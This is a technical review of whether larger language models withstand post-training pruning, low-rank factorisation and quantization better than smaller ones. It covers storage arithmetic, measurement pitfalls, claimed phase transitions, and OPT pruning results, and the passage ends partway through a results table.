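# Model size and tolerance to post-training compression in language models

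## What is being compressed and what is claimed about size

Post-training compression makes a finished language model smaller, with little or no further training, so that it fits into less memory or runs on cheaper hardware. Engineers delete some of the model's numbers, replace large tables of numbers with products of smaller ones, or store each number in fewer bits. As compression increases, the model's predictions usually stay nearly as good at first and then deteriorate fast. Many researchers hold that larger models tolerate more compression than smaller ones. "Tolerate more" has at least three senses, and the claim can hold for a model family in one sense but not in another.

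### Weights, loss and perplexity

The numbers in question are the model's weights, also called parameters, whose values training sets. Most current language models are transformers: stacks of layers that repeatedly update a vector for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets one position in the text draw on other positions, and it uses four weight matrices (query, key, value and output). The feed-forward block then works on each position separately, in Llama-style models with three matrices (gate, up and down). *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) gives the usual parameter count for such a model, leaving out the tables that turn tokens into vectors:

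N ≈ L × (4d² + 3df)

Here L is the number of layers, d the width of the vectors and f the width of the feed-forward block.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 80 layers, with d = 8,192 and f = 28,672, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its feed-forward matrices therefore hold about 56 billion weights. Attention holds only about 12 billion. This is fewer than the formula gives, because Llama 3 has 8 key-value heads for 64 attention heads, which makes its key and value matrices an eighth of full size. About four fifths of the model is therefore in the feed-forward blocks, and a method that compresses only attention cannot shrink it much. The balance differs between designs. In the older OPT-13B, *UnionSparse* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured 53.3% of storage for feed-forward weights and 26.6% for attention.

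Researchers can measure the damage from compression by running the model on a test text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, in nats per token, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Lower is better for both. A loss of 2.00 is a perplexity of 7.4, and a loss of 2.10 is a perplexity of 8.2. Adding a fixed amount to the loss multiplies perplexity by a fixed factor, so a one-point rise in perplexity reflects a larger increase in loss when perplexity starts lower. A rise from 5 to 6 adds 0.18 nats, while a rise from 30 to 31 adds only 0.03. Since larger models start at lower perplexity, comparing sizes by perplexity points makes their damage look smaller than it is. Jurafsky and Martin note in their textbook chapter *Large Language Models* that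 perplexity also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, so it compares models fairly only when they share a tokenizer.

Someone who wants a smaller model can train one or compress a larger one. Training requires a new pretraining run, whereas compression starts from existing weights and takes very little compute. *SparseGPT* (2023) reports that its pruning method, also called SparseGPT, can process models of about 175 billion parameters in under 4.5 hours. *A survey of model compression techniques* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that quantizing a model of that size with a method called OPTQ takes roughly four GPU hours. Such methods often need calibration data, a small text sample that they use to decide what to keep. The survey also counts distillation as compression, but this report treats it as training because it trains a separate small network to imitate the large one.

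Recovery training, a short round of further training after compression, is hard to place on either side of that line. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Compression Laws for Large Language Models*, used between 1 million and 25 million tokens for it. Nema, Kadiyala and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models*, found that it cut the degraded perplexity of aggressively pruned models by up to 97%. Curves measured with and without recovery training are therefore not comparable.

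### Pruning, low-rank factorisation and quantization

Pruning removes weights, in practice by setting them to zero. The simplest method removes the weights closest to zero, while SparseGPT and similar methods estimate how much each weight matters to a layer's output. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in a matrix. Structured pruning removes whole attention heads, channels or layers, which leaves a smaller dense model but usually does more harm for the same number of weights removed. Papers report the share of weights removed as sparsity. *SparseGPT* reports 60% sparsity on OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, or more than 100 billion weights removed from each model, with a negligible rise in perplexity.

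Low-rank factorisation replaces an m × n matrix with the product of an m × k matrix and a k × n matrix, where k, the rank, is smaller than both m and n. The usual method is singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components ordered by size and allows the k largest to be kept. The two factors hold k(m + n) numbers in place of mn. For a square matrix, this saves parameters only when k is below half the full rank, a limitation that *Dobi-SVD* (2025) sets out to remove. The cut in rank needed for a given saving depends on the matrix's shape. In Llama 3 70B, removing 20% of the parameters from a square 8,192 × 8,192 matrix means keeping about 3,280 of 8,192 components, while the same saving on an 8,192 × 28,672 feed-forward matrix leaves about 5,100. Papers also define "compression ratio" differently. *Dobi-SVD* defines it as the share of parameters kept, k(m + n)/mn. In *SVD-LLM*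 (2024), a compression ratio of 20% means that a fifth of the parameters have been removed, and Sengupta and colleagues use the term the same way for structured pruning. The plainest definition is original bytes divided by compressed bytes, which makes *SVD-LLM*'s 20% a ratio of 1.25.

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it at lower precision. A b-bit quantizer places 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels across the range of a group of weights and stores only the index of the level nearest each weight. With 4 bits and a range from −0.15 to 0.15, the 16 levels are 0.02 apart, and a weight of 0.033 becomes 0.03. Papers report bits per weight and sometimes also bits per activation, where activations are the intermediate values the model computes as it runs. For example, W4A4 means 4 bits per weight and 4 bits per activation. Only the bits per weight affect the size of the stored model.

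### How much space a 70-billion-parameter model takes

At 16 bits, each weight takes 2 bytes, so 70 billion weights take 140 GB. At 4 bits, each weight takes half a byte, for a total of 35 GB. The quantizer also has to store the range of each group of weights. Storing it as one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights brings the total to about 36 GB.

Pruning half of the weights leaves 70 GB of values from the original 140 GB, but the file must also record where in each matrix those values belong. The most compact simple scheme is a bitmap, which uses one bit per original weight to mark it as kept or deleted and adds another 8.75 GB.

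| 70 billion weights | Values | Positions | Total | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, unpruned | 140 GB | none | 140 GB | 1.0 |
| 4 bits, unpruned | 35 GB | none | 35 GB | 4.0 |
| 16 bits, half pruned, zeros stored | 140 GB | none | 140 GB | 1.0 |
| 16 bits, half pruned, bitmap | 70 GB | 8.75 GB | 78.75 GB | 1.8 |
| 16 bits, half pruned, 32-bit index per kept weight | 70 GB | 140 GB | 210 GB | 0.7 |
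| 4 bits, half pruned, bitmap | 17.5 GB | 8.75 GB | 26.25 GB | 5.3 |

The bitmap row is 56% of the original size, which is the theoretical figure for 50% sparsity in *Celty* (Yin and Panda, 2026). In deployment, *Celty* puts the bitmap format at about 64%, which would be 90 GB here, and its own format, which records the gaps between surviving weights, at about 63%. Storing a full 32-bit index for each surviving weight makes the pruned model larger than the original. If the software keeps the zeros in an ordinary matrix, pruning saves nothing, as Nema and colleagues observed when they ran pruned models on ordinary processors.

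When half of a model's weights are deleted, the bitmap recording the positions of the surviving weights takes a larger share of storage if those weights are stored in fewer bits. The surviving values take eight times as much space as the bitmap at 16 bits, but only twice as much at 4 bits. Deleting half of the weights of a 4-bit model therefore saves a quarter of its bytes. Jiang and colleagues designed their storage format to reduce this overhead by letting several groups of weights share one bitmap.

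Compressing a model into a smaller file does not necessarily make it run faster. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) reports that, in a test on a single layer, a combination of low-rank and sparse matrices cut storage from 23.07 MB to 10.49 MB but made the layer 37 times slower, because the processor had to fetch scattered entries. Purpose-built software can run such layers much faster, but storage, speed and the share of the model removed are still separate quantities, so researchers have to specify which one they hold fixed when they make a claim about tolerance.

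### Where the claim about size came from

The claim goes back to Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Train Large, Then Compress* (the conference proceedings list the paper as *Train Big, Then Compress*). They focused mainly on the compute needed for training. Larger transformers reach a given quality in fewer steps, so on a fixed budget they recommended training a very large model and stopping early. Because the resulting model takes a lot of compute to run, they proposed compressing it.

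Li and colleagues worked with RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words rather than by predicting the next one. They varied the depth from 3 to 24 layers and the width from 256 to 1,536, and trained on about 3.4 billion words from Wikipedia and books. For the compression tests, they trained every model for the same 1,000,000 seconds, about eleven and a half days, so the larger ones took fewer steps. They then fine-tuned each model on two classification tasks before compressing it. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SST-2, it decides whether a sentence is positive or negative.

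In the quantization test, they stored every parameter in 8, 6 or 4 bits without retraining the model. With fewer than 4 bits, accuracy fell severely. The pruning test did include retraining. They removed the smallest 15% of weights, then fine-tuned the model until it returned to 99.5% of its original accuracy or completed one pass through the data. They repeated this until they had removed up to 90% of the weights.

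Li and colleagues plotted accuracy against memory and found that for most memory budgets, the most accurate model was a large one, heavily compressed. Wallace (2020) writes in *Speeding up transformer training and inference by increasing model size*, a summary of the work, that the deepest model, with about 200 million parameters, could be heavily pruned without losing much accuracy, while a 6-layer model degraded badly. At most budgets, a model with 24 layers of width 768 withstood pruning better than one with 12 layers of width 1,536. Pruning and quantization also combined well, and pruning 30–40% of the weights before storing the rest in 6 to 8 bits was particularly effective. The average change in the weights after compression was smaller in the deeper models, both at 4 bits and at 60% sparsity.

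They considered another explanation, that the large models compressed well because they were undertrained. To test it, they fine-tuned from checkpoints at several stages of pretraining and quantized each result to 4 bits. The drop in accuracy depended strongly on model size but very little on the pretraining stage. This is decent evidence against this explanation, though it covers only quantization, on one task, over the range of training they could run.

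It is less clear how far these results apply to current models. A 70-billion-parameter model has 350 times as many parameters as the deepest RoBERTa. Li and colleagues measured classification accuracy after fine-tuning, and a classifier can keep choosing the right label while its probabilities shift substantially, so a flat accuracy curve does not imply a flat loss curve. Their pruning plots also count only nonzero parameters, leaving out the storage needed to record where those parameters are. They noted that earlier studies had found larger, more accurate models harder to compress, but those studies concerned distillation.

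Later papers make the claim about modern models. *SparseGPT* states that "larger models are more compressible", meaning that they lose less accuracy at a fixed sparsity. *UniComp* (2026) repeats the finding for models from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The smallest lost the most: after pruning, models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters kept as little as 6–25% of their reasoning performance. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) dissent in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They damaged the attention heads that retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence, and found that the rest of the network made up for most of the damage in smaller models but little of it in larger ones. But they matched models by the damage done to those heads, not by the share of weights removed, so a large model could make up for less of a given amount of damage and still be damaged less by a given amount of pruning.

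### Three claims that can come apart

Write L(N, c) for the loss of a model with N parameters after an amount of compression c, and ΔL(N, c) for the increase over the same model uncompressed. "Larger models tolerate compression better" can then mean any of the following:

1. Later inflection. The inflection point (strictly, a knee in the curve) is the amount of compression at which ΔL reaches a loss tolerance fixed in advance. The claim is that it comes at a larger c when N is larger.
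2. Smaller increase. At the same share removed, or the same number of bits, ΔL is smaller when N is larger.
3. Equal bytes. A large model compressed to the size of a small one has a lower loss than the small one.

*SparseGPT* and *UniComp* claim the smaller increase for larger models. Li and colleagues also report smaller accuracy drops, but they base their main advice on comparing models at equal bytes, the only one of these comparisons that can guide a hardware purchase. Sengupta and colleagues report the opposite for structured pruning, where lightly compressed small models outperformed heavily compressed larger ones at similar parameter counts.

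If the large model's loss increase is smaller at every c, its inflection point comes later, whatever increase is tolerated. The reverse does not follow, because the two curves can cross. The equal-bytes claim holds whenever ΔL for the large model is less than the gap between the two uncompressed losses, so it can be true even if the large model is no more tolerant of compression, provided its uncompressed loss is low enough.

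The following example uses made-up losses for models of 2 and 8 billion parameters at 16 bits. The pruning is structured, so there are no positions to store.

| Share removed | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 GB, loss 2.40 | 16 GB, loss 2.10 |
| 25% | 3 GB, loss 2.42 (+0.02) | 12 GB, loss 2.11 (+0.01) |
| 50% | 2 GB, loss 2.55 (+0.15) | 8 GB, loss 2.18 (+0.08) |
| 75% | 1 GB, loss 3.10 (+0.70) | 4 GB, loss 3.00 (+0.90) |

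With a loss tolerance of 0.10 nats and linear interpolation between the measured points, the small model reaches its inflection point at about 40% removed and the large one at about 51%, so the large model does inflect later. At 75% removed, though, the large model's loss has increased more, and at 4 GB its loss is 3.00, compared with 2.40 for the uncompressed small model. The later inflection also depends on the tolerance. At 0.50 nats, the large model reaches the threshold first, at about 63% removed, compared with about 66% for the small one.

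Suppose instead that the same two models are quantized to 4 bits, and that the small model's loss rises from 2.40 to 2.45 and the large one's from 2.10 to 2.25. The large model now takes 4 GB, as much as the small one did at 16 bits, and has a lower loss than the small one had at that precision (2.25 versus 2.40). The large model's loss rose three times as much as the small model's, but it is still lower because it started 0.30 nats lower.

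## Locating the point where loss starts to rise

Testers compare two measurements to determine whether a 70-billion-parameter model reaches its inflection point later than a 7-billion-parameter one. Each measurement depends on the tester's choices, so two teams can run the same method on the same models and still disagree about which model reaches its inflection point first.

### The measurement in order

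1. Choose models from one family, with a shared tokenizer and sizes as far apart as the hardware allows. Measure each one's loss uncompressed.
2. Fix the compression method, including which matrices it applies to and whether any recovery training follows.
3. Fix the calibration data and the test text, with no overlap between them.
4. Sweep the compression level from nothing to well past the point where the model fails, with finer steps where the loss climbs.
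5. Plot the loss increase ΔL, in nats, against the compression level, with one curve per model.
6. Draw the loss tolerance ε across the plot. The tester should have written it down before seeing any curve.
7. Find where each curve crosses the tolerance, interpolating between the measured points.
8. Repeat with other random seeds, other samples of calibration data and several other tolerances.

This requires many runs. Sengupta and colleagues needed more than 1,000 experiments to cover structured pruning alone, on models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters at 10% to 90% compression.

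Step 2 matters because a pruning percentage may apply to only part of the model. *Capability-Guided Compression* (Gupta, 2026) pruned GPT-2 Medium, an older model with 355 million parameters, to "50% global retention". The pruning applied only to the output matrices of the attention heads, which hold about 25 million weights, so it removed about 3.5% of the model. Perplexity rose from 26.68 to 27.57 under uniform pruning, an increase in loss of 0.033 nats. Such a small increase would be remarkable if half the model had been removed, but it is much less so for 3.5%.

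Changing the calibration data can change which weights a method deletes. The pruning method Wanda scores each weight by its absolute value multiplied by the norm of its input, measured over the calibration text, and deletes the lowest-scoring weights first. Suppose one weight is 0.02 and its input has norm 50, while another is 0.10 and its input has norm 5. The scores are 1.0 and 0.5, so Wanda deletes the larger weight first. On a different text, where the second input has norm 15, the second score becomes 1.5 and the order reverses. *UniComp* reports that calibration data chosen for reasoning improved the reasoning performance of pruned models by up to 50%. A loss curve therefore describes a particular combination of model, method and calibration sample. Sengupta and colleagues included both a pruning method that needs calibration data and one that does not, which helps to check whether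 an ordering of model sizes depends on the sample.

A smaller tolerance requires a longer test text. Gupta measured perplexity on 32 sequences of 512 tokens, or 16,384 tokens. It makes sense to run the original and compressed models on the same tokens and average the per-token differences in loss, since most of the variation in loss comes from some tokens being harder than others for both models. If those differences had a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the standard error of their mean would be about 0.004 nats, and somewhat more in practice because neighbouring tokens are not independent. That precision is good enough for a tolerance of 0.1 nats but poor for one of 0.01.

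Results can vary considerably with the random seed. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight instruction-tuned models in seven ways, four of them random, such as adding noise or zeroing weights. When they repeated the same random damage at the same strength with a second seed, accuracy on the same task differed by a median of 11.7 percentage points. Loss averaged over a long text should vary less than accuracy on one short task, but a single run per model is still weak evidence for a small difference between sizes. For methods such as Wanda, which make no random choices once they have their calibration text, the seed only affects which text is chosen.

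For the interpolation, take the last measured level c₁ before the crossing and the first level c₂ after it:

c* = c₁ + (c₂ − c₁) × (ε − ΔL₁) / (ΔL₂ − ΔL₁)

Loss usually curves upwards between two measured points, so a straight line between them lies above the true curve and reaches the tolerance too early. If the tolerance is 0.10 and ΔL is 0.02 at 50% removed and 0.40 at 60%, linear interpolation puts the crossing at 52.1%. Interpolating the logarithm of ΔL instead puts it at 55.4%. Supporting a claimed difference of three percentage points between two model sizes would therefore require measurements spaced more closely than every 10 points.

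### A knee is usually not an inflection

When researchers talk about the inflection point of a compression curve, they nearly always mean its knee, where a nearly flat curve starts to climb. The knee can be far from the inflection point in the mathematical sense, which is where a curve bending upwards starts to bend downwards, or the reverse.

Consider an invented curve in which the loss increase eventually levels off because the model has nothing left to lose:

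ΔL(s) = 9 / (1 + e^(−20(s − 0.7)))

Here s is the share of the model removed, and ΔL is the resulting increase in loss. ΔL passes a tolerance of 0.10 nats at about s = 0.48, which is the relevant figure for deciding how far to compress a model. The curve's inflection point is at s = 0.7, where ΔL is 4.5 nats and perplexity is 90 times its original value. The model is already useless by then, although its loss rises more slowly with further compression.

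Some curves have no inflection point, and their knee depends on how someone draws the plot. Take ΔL(s) = 0.001 × e^(10s), which bends upwards everywhere. On a vertical axis that ends at 1 nat, the curve leaves the top of the plot at 69% removed. On an axis that ends at 0.1 nats, it leaves at 46%. The two plots have the same shape apart from this shift, so the apparent corner also moves 23 points to the left. The point of greatest curvature also moves when the axes are rescaled, so it does not give a fixed knee either. A fixed tolerance gives a number that another tester can reproduce, although it does not mark a natural boundary in such a curve.

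### How units move the knee

A rise in perplexity from 20 to 22 and a rise from 5 to 5.5 are the same increase in loss, 0.095 nats, but the first looks four times as large on a perplexity axis. The axis also makes bends in the curve look sharper, and it can show a bend where the loss has none. Suppose a model starts at a perplexity of 10 and its loss rises by 0.5 nats for every 10% of its weights removed. The loss curve is a straight line, but perplexity goes from 10 to 16, 27, 45, 74, 122 and 201, so the model appears to degrade slowly at first and then collapse.

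In quantization, plotting loss against bits can make a smooth increase look like a sudden one. Rounding to evenly spaced levels produces an average squared error of Δ²/12, where Δ is the spacing between levels. Removing one bit roughly doubles the spacing and so quadruples the squared error. If the loss increase is proportional to squared error, which is a fair approximation for small errors near a minimum of the loss, then an increase of 0.01 nats at 5 bits becomes 0.04 at 4 bits, 0.16 at 3 and 0.64 at 2. On a plot against bits, the model appears to tolerate quantization well down to 4 bits and fail below 3, even though the loss increase in this example is proportional to the square of the spacing throughout.

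### When the tolerance decides the winner

In this invented example, a small model has a perplexity of 15 before compression and a large one has a perplexity of 7. As compression increases, the small model starts to deteriorate later than the large one but then fails more quickly.

| Share removed | Small model, ΔL | Large model, ΔL |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 40% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.10 |
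| 60% | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 1.60 | 0.80 |

Linear interpolation gives these inflection points:

| Loss tolerance | Small model | Large model | Later inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats | 47.5% | 40.0% | small |
| 0.10 nats | 51.2% | 50.0% | small, barely |
| 0.20 nats | 54.1% | 56.7% | large |
| 0.50 nats | 60.8% | 64.5% | large |

The models' order changes at a tolerance of about 0.13 nats. If each crossing varied by two points either way across repeated runs, the result at 0.10 would be a tie, but the small model would still lead at 0.05.

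A tolerance of one point of perplexity would allow the large model about twice the increase in loss that it allows the small one. Going from 7 to 8 is 0.134 nats for the large model, while going from 15 to 16 is 0.065 nats for the small one. With this tolerance, the small model crosses at 50.1% and the large one at 52.2%, so the large model appears to tolerate more compression. With 0.065 nats for both, the large model crosses at 42.9%, about seven percentage points before the small one.

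The right tolerance for the rise in loss depends on the purpose. A sensible one is small compared with the difference in loss between neighbouring sizes in the family, because otherwise a compressed model can stay within the tolerance and still have a higher loss than the next smaller model uncompressed. Reporting the compression level at which each model exceeds three or four different tolerances requires no extra runs once the sweep is done, and it shows whether the sizes rank in the same order at each tolerance.

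### Critical levels in the Pythia models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, applied the threshold method to Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same data in the same order. They wanted to compare compressibility with the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of low-loss weight settings shrinks as the permitted loss falls. They used checkpoints from several stages of each model's training, for models ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

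Their quantizer has two settings, an even number n_q and a cutoff m. It first moves any weight outside the range from −m to m to the nearer end of that range. It then rounds every weight to a multiple of

Δ = m / (n_q/2 − 1)

With n_q = 16, the spacing is m/7 and there are 15 possible values, from −m through zero to m. Storing each value takes about log₂ n_q bits, or 4 in this case. A smaller m gives finer spacing but distorts more of the large weights, so Urdshals and colleagues searched for the m that minimised the loss at each n_q. They define the critical n_q as the smallest n_q at which the loss increases by no more than ε. A higher critical n_q means a less compressible model. Counting levels instead of bits gives a finer scale, since a sweep in whole bits goes from 8 levels straight to 16, while theirs can also test 10, 12 and 14.

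Urdshals and colleagues set ε at 0.5 nats because the quantization curves had a visible knee at about that height. An increase of 0.5 nats multiplies perplexity by about 1.65, so a model with a perplexity of 8 is allowed to reach 13.2. Few people would deploy a model that degraded, but the study tracked how compressibility changes over training, which does not require the compressed model to be usable. They also tried three values of ε and found curves of similar shape, which supports their comparison with the local learning coefficient but does not guarantee that the order of two model sizes would be the same at 0.05 nats.

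The researchers had more trouble with low-rank factorisation. Late in training, the 6.9-billion-parameter model had its knee at a loss increase of between 1 and 1.5 nats, where perplexity is 2.7 to 4.5 times its original value. They kept ε at 0.5 for consistency, which was the right decision for comparing models, because using each curve's own knee would have allowed the largest model two or three times the loss increase of the others. They measured compression as the number of parameters in the whole model after factorisation divided by the number before. In the smallest Pythia models, most parameters are in the tables that convert between tokens and vectors, which they did not compress, so this fraction stayed close to 1 however much they compressed the layers. A raw comparison of critical fractions between the smallest and largest models would therefore partly measure the size of those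 tables.

They also pruned randomly chosen attention heads, then retrained for 1,000 steps. They did not compute critical values from several of the resulting curves because those curves were too rugged. Averaging over many random choices of heads might have smoothed them. If a curve crosses the tolerance, dips back under it and crosses again, the first crossing is the cautious choice, but a tester who sees this should probably distrust any single number.

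### Reported transition ranges

Ma and colleagues give the best-known ranges for language models in "Phase transitions in large language model compression" (npj Artificial Intelligence, 2026). According to Gupta's summary, they found that performance collapses once compression passes a critical level, which they call a phase transition point, and that this level differs between compression methods. The right-hand column below gives the ranges as compression ratios relative to 16-bit weights. These ratios include the storage needed for a bitmap in unstructured pruning and for one 16-bit scale per 128 weights in quantization.

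| Method | Reported transition | Compression ratio there |
|---|---|---|
| Structured pruning | 30–45% removed | 1.4–1.8 |
| Unstructured pruning | 55–65% removed | 2.0–2.4 |
| Quantization | 3 bits | 5.1 |
| Low-rank reduction | 16–40% reduction | 1.2–1.7, if of parameters |

The last row needs the condition because it is unclear from Gupta's summary which quantity is reduced by 16–40%. If it were the rank of a square matrix, the factors would take up more space than the original matrix. The methods differ much more in bytes than in percentages, and quantization compresses the model more than twice as much as any other method before its transition.

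The same group's earlier preprint, *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives somewhat different figures. It puts the collapse under structured pruning at about 50%, even with fine-tuning afterwards, which is above the later range of 30–45%. It reports that unstructured pruning is stable below 60%, which fits the later range for that method, and it also puts the threshold for quantization at 3 bits. But directly after describing a collapse below 3 bits, it reports that 2-bit models kept more than 90% of baseline performance. These two statements are hard to reconcile if they describe the same models and the same measure.

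The preprint also describes structured pruning as causing "immediate performance degradation", long before the collapse at 50%. With a tolerance of 0.05 nats, a model pruned this way would reach its inflection point early. The transition ranges therefore show where models fail badly, and a tester who treats them as safe limits could accept considerable damage.

In the preprint, Ma and colleagues cite two earlier results on model size. In one, Llama-2-70B kept a high score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after losing 40% of its layers. In the other, models above about 10 billion parameters, such as OPT-66B and BLOOM-176B, lost more accuracy than smaller ones when both weights and activations were reduced to low precision. The first result would support a later transition for large models only if it were compared with the same sweep on smaller models from the same family.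 Gupta's summary does not break the ranges down by model size, so they do not show whether a 70-billion-parameter model passes its transition later than a 7-billion-parameter one.

### Whether "phase transition" is earned

A steep curve alone does not establish a phase transition in the physicist's sense. Water freezes at a definite temperature, and near a continuous transition, such as a magnet losing its magnetism, measured quantities follow power laws in the distance from the critical point. These changes are slightly blurred in a finite system, so physicists look at how the curves change as the system grows.

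Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, looked for power laws of this kind in two small image classifiers, one fully connected with four layers and one convolutional with five. Both learned to recognise handwritten characters, from the digit set MNIST and the harder Japanese set KMNIST. They deleted the smallest weights in 5,000 equal steps and fine-tuned the network after every step. Accuracy barely changed until about 98% of the connections were gone, and in the fully connected network it collapsed at around 1% remaining. Near the collapse they fitted

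A ∝ (p − p_c)^μ

where A is accuracy, p is the share of connections remaining, p_c is the critical share and μ is the exponent. The exponents were broadly consistent, although for the fully connected network on KMNIST the data fluctuated too much to give a reliable value.

This is reasonable evidence for a transition in those networks under that procedure, but it applies poorly to post-training compression, which involves little or no retraining. Pesce and colleagues found that without fine-tuning, performance fell quickly and "critical behavior is obscured". The mechanism probably differs too. They compare the collapse to percolation, in which a network loses so many links that no path crosses it. This is plausible when only 1% of connections remain, but a language model that fails at 60% sparsity is far from disconnected. Each output of a matrix with 8,192 inputs still depends on more than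 3,000 of them.

Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, made a stronger case, again on MNIST. They switched off random neurons in networks trained on 10,000 to 60,000 images. For each training-set size, they averaged over 20 training runs and 100 random selections of neurons per run. In networks that had trained with 10% of their neurons switched off at random, the loss curves for different training-set sizes all crossed when about 60% of the neurons were off. More training data lowered the loss below that point and raised it above. Curves that were merely steep would not easily share a crossing point.

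The equivalent test for language models would vary model size instead of the amount of data. If the ΔL curves for one family all crossed at the same share removed and grew steeper with size, the case for a phase transition would be much stronger. Larger models would then tolerate compression better below the crossing and worse above it, so the effect of size would depend on the share removed.

Much of the evidence for cliffs rests on accuracy, which can fall abruptly even when damage builds up gradually. Pan and colleagues chose loss as their main measure because accuracy counts a correct answer the same whether the model gives it 99% or 51% confidence. Wang and Bagci propose a mechanism that could produce such falls in language models. In their account, a model keeps getting a question right while its margin over the best wrong answer is larger than the disturbance from the damage. When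 many questions have similar margins, the model starts getting them wrong at about the same time. *Breaking the Compression Barrier* (2026) shows accuracy cliffs in two image networks, VGG16 and a vision transformer, at boundaries that vary with the model and the pruning settings. Those cliffs may partly result from using accuracy as the measure.

Wang and Bagci fitted a smooth curve, exp(−n·h), to the decline in language models' accuracy, where h is the strength of the damage and n is how fragile the task is. They rescaled each task's accuracy so that 1 was the intact model's score and 0 was chance. Across the pruning and quantization methods, the curve explained 70% to 93% of the variance. This gives limited support for gradual decline, because the formula allows h to depend on the amount of compression in any way. A sudden drop in accuracy between 50% and 60% sparsity would appear as a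 jump in h. The fit does show that tasks decline together, each at its own rate.

Removing whole layers may be an exception, with a definite point of collapse and an identifiable cause. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, a 2026 paper, locates the layer at which a model's internal state switches to favouring the correct answer option. The paper reports that the model keeps its choice when layers after the switch are pruned, but fails when pruning reaches the layers before it. In Qwen3-4B the switch comes at layer 30, which leaves only about a sixth of the depth to prune, and the model collapses early. Across pairs of models and tasks, the position of the switch correlated at −0.96 with the share of layers removed when performance collapsed. The point of collapse therefore depends on where in its depth a model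 settles on an answer, which need not follow its parameter count.

"Knee" is the safer word for the other methods until someone shows the scaling behaviour. A tester can get some indication of how sharp the rise is from an ordinary sweep by changing the tolerance and seeing how far the crossing moves. At a sharp transition it should hardly move. In the invented pair above, raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.50 nats moves the small model's crossing by 13 points and the large model's by more than 24, so loss rises gradually in both models, and much more gradually in the large one.

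## Testing the claim by pruning models of different sizes

Pruning experiments cover an unusually wide range of sizes within one family, Meta's OPT, released in 2022, which runs from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. In OPT, the claim that larger models tolerate compression better holds up well with a good pruning method. The claim is much weaker in later families, and the ranking of sizes by tolerance often changes with the rule for choosing which weights to delete.

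### Three ways to choose weights

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Wanda, which multiplies each weight's size by the norm of its input and deletes the weights with the lowest products. Wanda ranks these products separately for each output, so every output loses the same share of its inputs. With half of the weights deleted, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 7.26 under Wanda and 17.29 under magnitude pruning. Ranking magnitudes separately for each output gave 13.41, so most of the improvement comes from the input norms.

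SparseGPT tries to keep each layer's output the same. Given a layer's weights W and calibration inputs X, it looks for a mask M of zeros and ones, and new weights Ŵ, that minimise

‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Finding the best mask exactly is intractable for large layers, so SparseGPT approximates it with a formula from the early 1990s called Optimal Brain Surgeon. When weight w_m goes, the best change to the other weights feeding the same output, and the squared error that remains, are

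δ = −(w_m / [H⁻¹]_mm) × H⁻¹_{:,m}  and  ε = w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm

Here H = XXᵀ measures how the inputs vary together, and H⁻¹_{:,m} is column m of its inverse. SparseGPT deletes the weights with the smallest ε. Sun and colleagues show that ε becomes the square of the Wanda score if H is treated as diagonal, ignoring correlations between inputs. Unlike SparseGPT, Wanda leaves the surviving weights unchanged.

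In an invented example, an output has two inputs, with weights of 0.2 and 0.5. On two calibration tokens, the first input has the values 10 and 8, and the second has 1 and 2. Magnitude pruning deletes the smaller weight, 0.2. Wanda multiplies each weight by the norm of its input. The norms are 12.8 and 2.24, so the scores are 2.56 and 1.12, and Wanda deletes the 0.5. SparseGPT also deletes the 0.5, but then raises the other weight from 0.2 to 0.279 so that the first input replaces part of the second input's contribution.

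| Method | Remaining weight | Output, token 1 | Output, token 2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | both | 2.50 | 2.60 | 0 |
| Magnitude | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 6.56 |
| Wanda | 0.2 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| SparseGPT | 0.279 | 2.79 | 2.23 | 0.22 |

Doing this exactly would require a separate matrix inversion for every output. SparseGPT works through the inputs in a fixed order and adjusts only the weights it has not yet reached, so all outputs can share the same inverses. It is still far slower than Wanda. Sun and colleagues timed the scoring step on LLaMA-65B at 1,353 seconds for SparseGPT and 5.6 seconds for Wanda.

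### OPT from 125 million to 175 billion parameters

The main evidence for the claim comes from *SparseGPT*, which removed half the weights from every linear layer of nine OPT models without retraining them. The perplexities below were measured on WikiText-2, a test set of Wikipedia articles, and the changes in loss are calculated from them.

| OPT size | Unpruned | SparseGPT, 50% | Change in nats | Magnitude, 50% | Change in nats |
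|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 27.66 | 36.85 | +0.287 | 193 | +1.94 |
| 350M | 22.00 | 31.58 | +0.361 | 97.8 | +1.49 |
| 1.3B | 14.62 | 17.46 | +0.178 | 17,000 | +7.06 |
| 2.7B | 12.47 | 13.48 | +0.078 | 265 | +3.06 |
| 6.7B | 10.86 | 11.55 | +0.062 | 969 | +4.49 |
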